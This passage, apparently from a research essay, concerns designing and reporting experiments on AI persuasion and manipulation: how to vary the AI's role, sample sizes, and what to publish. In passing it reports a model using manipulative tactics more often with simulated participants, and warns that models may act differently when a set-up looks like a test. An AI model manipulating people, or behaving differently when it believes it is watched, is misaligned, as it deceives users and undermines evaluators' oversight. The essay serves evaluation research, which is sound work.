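There is a reasonable case for not varying the role in most tests, because labels have often had small effects or none that researchers could detect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's "AI-generated" label made no meaningful difference to persuasion, and Gallegos and colleagues found much the same for written messages. The drop in review quality under an "AI employee" label appeared only among managers whose companies already had AI agents on the organisation chart. If most role effects are this small or this narrow, varying the role in a routine test will usually add a lot of work without revealing an effect.

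The number of possible roles has no natural limit. A developer could call the same system an adviser, analyst, coach, assistant or expert, and each name could come with different instructions and powers. Comparing every pair of ten names would take 45 tests, and two or three would probably look significant by chance even if the names had no effect.

A developer who can afford only one extra experiment may learn more by testing a second subject area than a second role. Because their results varied so much, Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing a model in the high-stakes subject areas and countries where people will use it. They could not tell whether results differed between subject areas because the model behaved differently, because people were more or less receptive, or both. A crossed design would separate these two explanations.

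This case is strongest against changing labels. Most of the null results come from varying whether people know that something is an AI, or what the AI is called, while keeping the model's task the same. When Salvi and colleagues changed the task, they found a 34-point difference, which an experiment with a few hundred people could easily detect. It is reasonable to skip comparing an "assistant" with an "adviser" but still require a comparison between an AI that lists options and one that promotes them.

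### Cheaper ways to cover more roles

A developer can start without participants by giving the model the same few hundred opening messages under each role's instructions and comparing how many facts it supplies, how often it makes recommendations, and how often it uses manipulative tactics. If the replies are nearly identical, the instructions probably won't change the model's influence much. The opening messages should come from real users, since Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics about twice as often with simulated participants as with real ones.

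A small pilot survey can test whether people notice and believe a description of the AI, but it cannot measure the description's effect on persuasion. If Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had first asked a hundred people what they thought they were talking to, they would have found that almost all of them already thought it was an AI, so labeling it as one would inform almost no one. Even with 200 people in four groups and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on an interaction is about 14 points, so a developer who dropped a role because it looked harmless in the pilot would be relying mostly on luck.

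For the full experiment, three or four roles that differ in task or authority are usually more informative than ten that differ only in name. They might include the most common role, the role that appeared most influential in the earlier checks, and one in which the AI selects material or acts without being asked each time.

A developer that wants an average across many roles can sample them from real use. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) groups the roles that people write into system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The groups include technical assistants, professional experts such as accountants, characters with a personality, creative specialists and service identities. The developer could draw roles at random from each group in proportion to how often they occur in its own records.

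The experiment need not measure the AI's influence in every role precisely. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr spread 1,500 people over 60 policies, or about 25 per policy. That is far too few to judge any one policy, but enough for an average that doesn't depend on a single topic. Spreading 3,000 people over 20 roles would also work, and would give a rough idea of how much influence varies between roles. To find the most influential role, the developer would need larger groups and a second test.

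Artificial roles carry a further risk because a model may behave differently when the set-up looks like a test than it would with real users. For example, a prompt to advise an unnamed town with no files and only one pending decision looks little like a real council's system. Two roles could then appear to differ because one set-up is more obviously a test. Researchers can reduce this risk by using a real product's prompts, documents and tools, and by checking whether the model's tactics in the experiment match those in real conversations with the same role.

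### What researchers should publish about the role

Publishing the role costs almost nothing and helps even when a test uses only one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a systematic review of 52 studies that recommend practices for AI evaluation, found agreement that communication and reporting are weak points. *Principles and Guidelines* calls on researchers to share participants' instructions and the prompts they gave the AI. For a test of persuasion or manipulation, the minimum would be:

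- the exact words participants read about the AI, including its name, its supposed purpose and anything in the consent form
- the model's full instructions
- what the AI did, who had the final say, and what happened if the participant did nothing
- what the control group saw, and who supposedly wrote it
- what participants afterwards thought the AI was and whom it worked for

Developers may not want to publish a prompt that makes their model manipulative. They could instead give the prompt to an independent auditor and publish a description that states the role, the goal and whether the prompt asked for particular tactics.

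*Principles and Guidelines* also offers a template for a well-scoped claim, which names the population, the treatment, the comparison and the limits of the result. With the role added, a claim about the invented experiment might read: "Among British adults considering a town budget, a conversation with this model, instructed to act as an adviser and introduced as one, raised support for the proposal by 10 points compared with no conversation. We did not test it as a companion or with the power to set the budget." A council planning to let the model set budgets would know from the last sentence that it needed another test.
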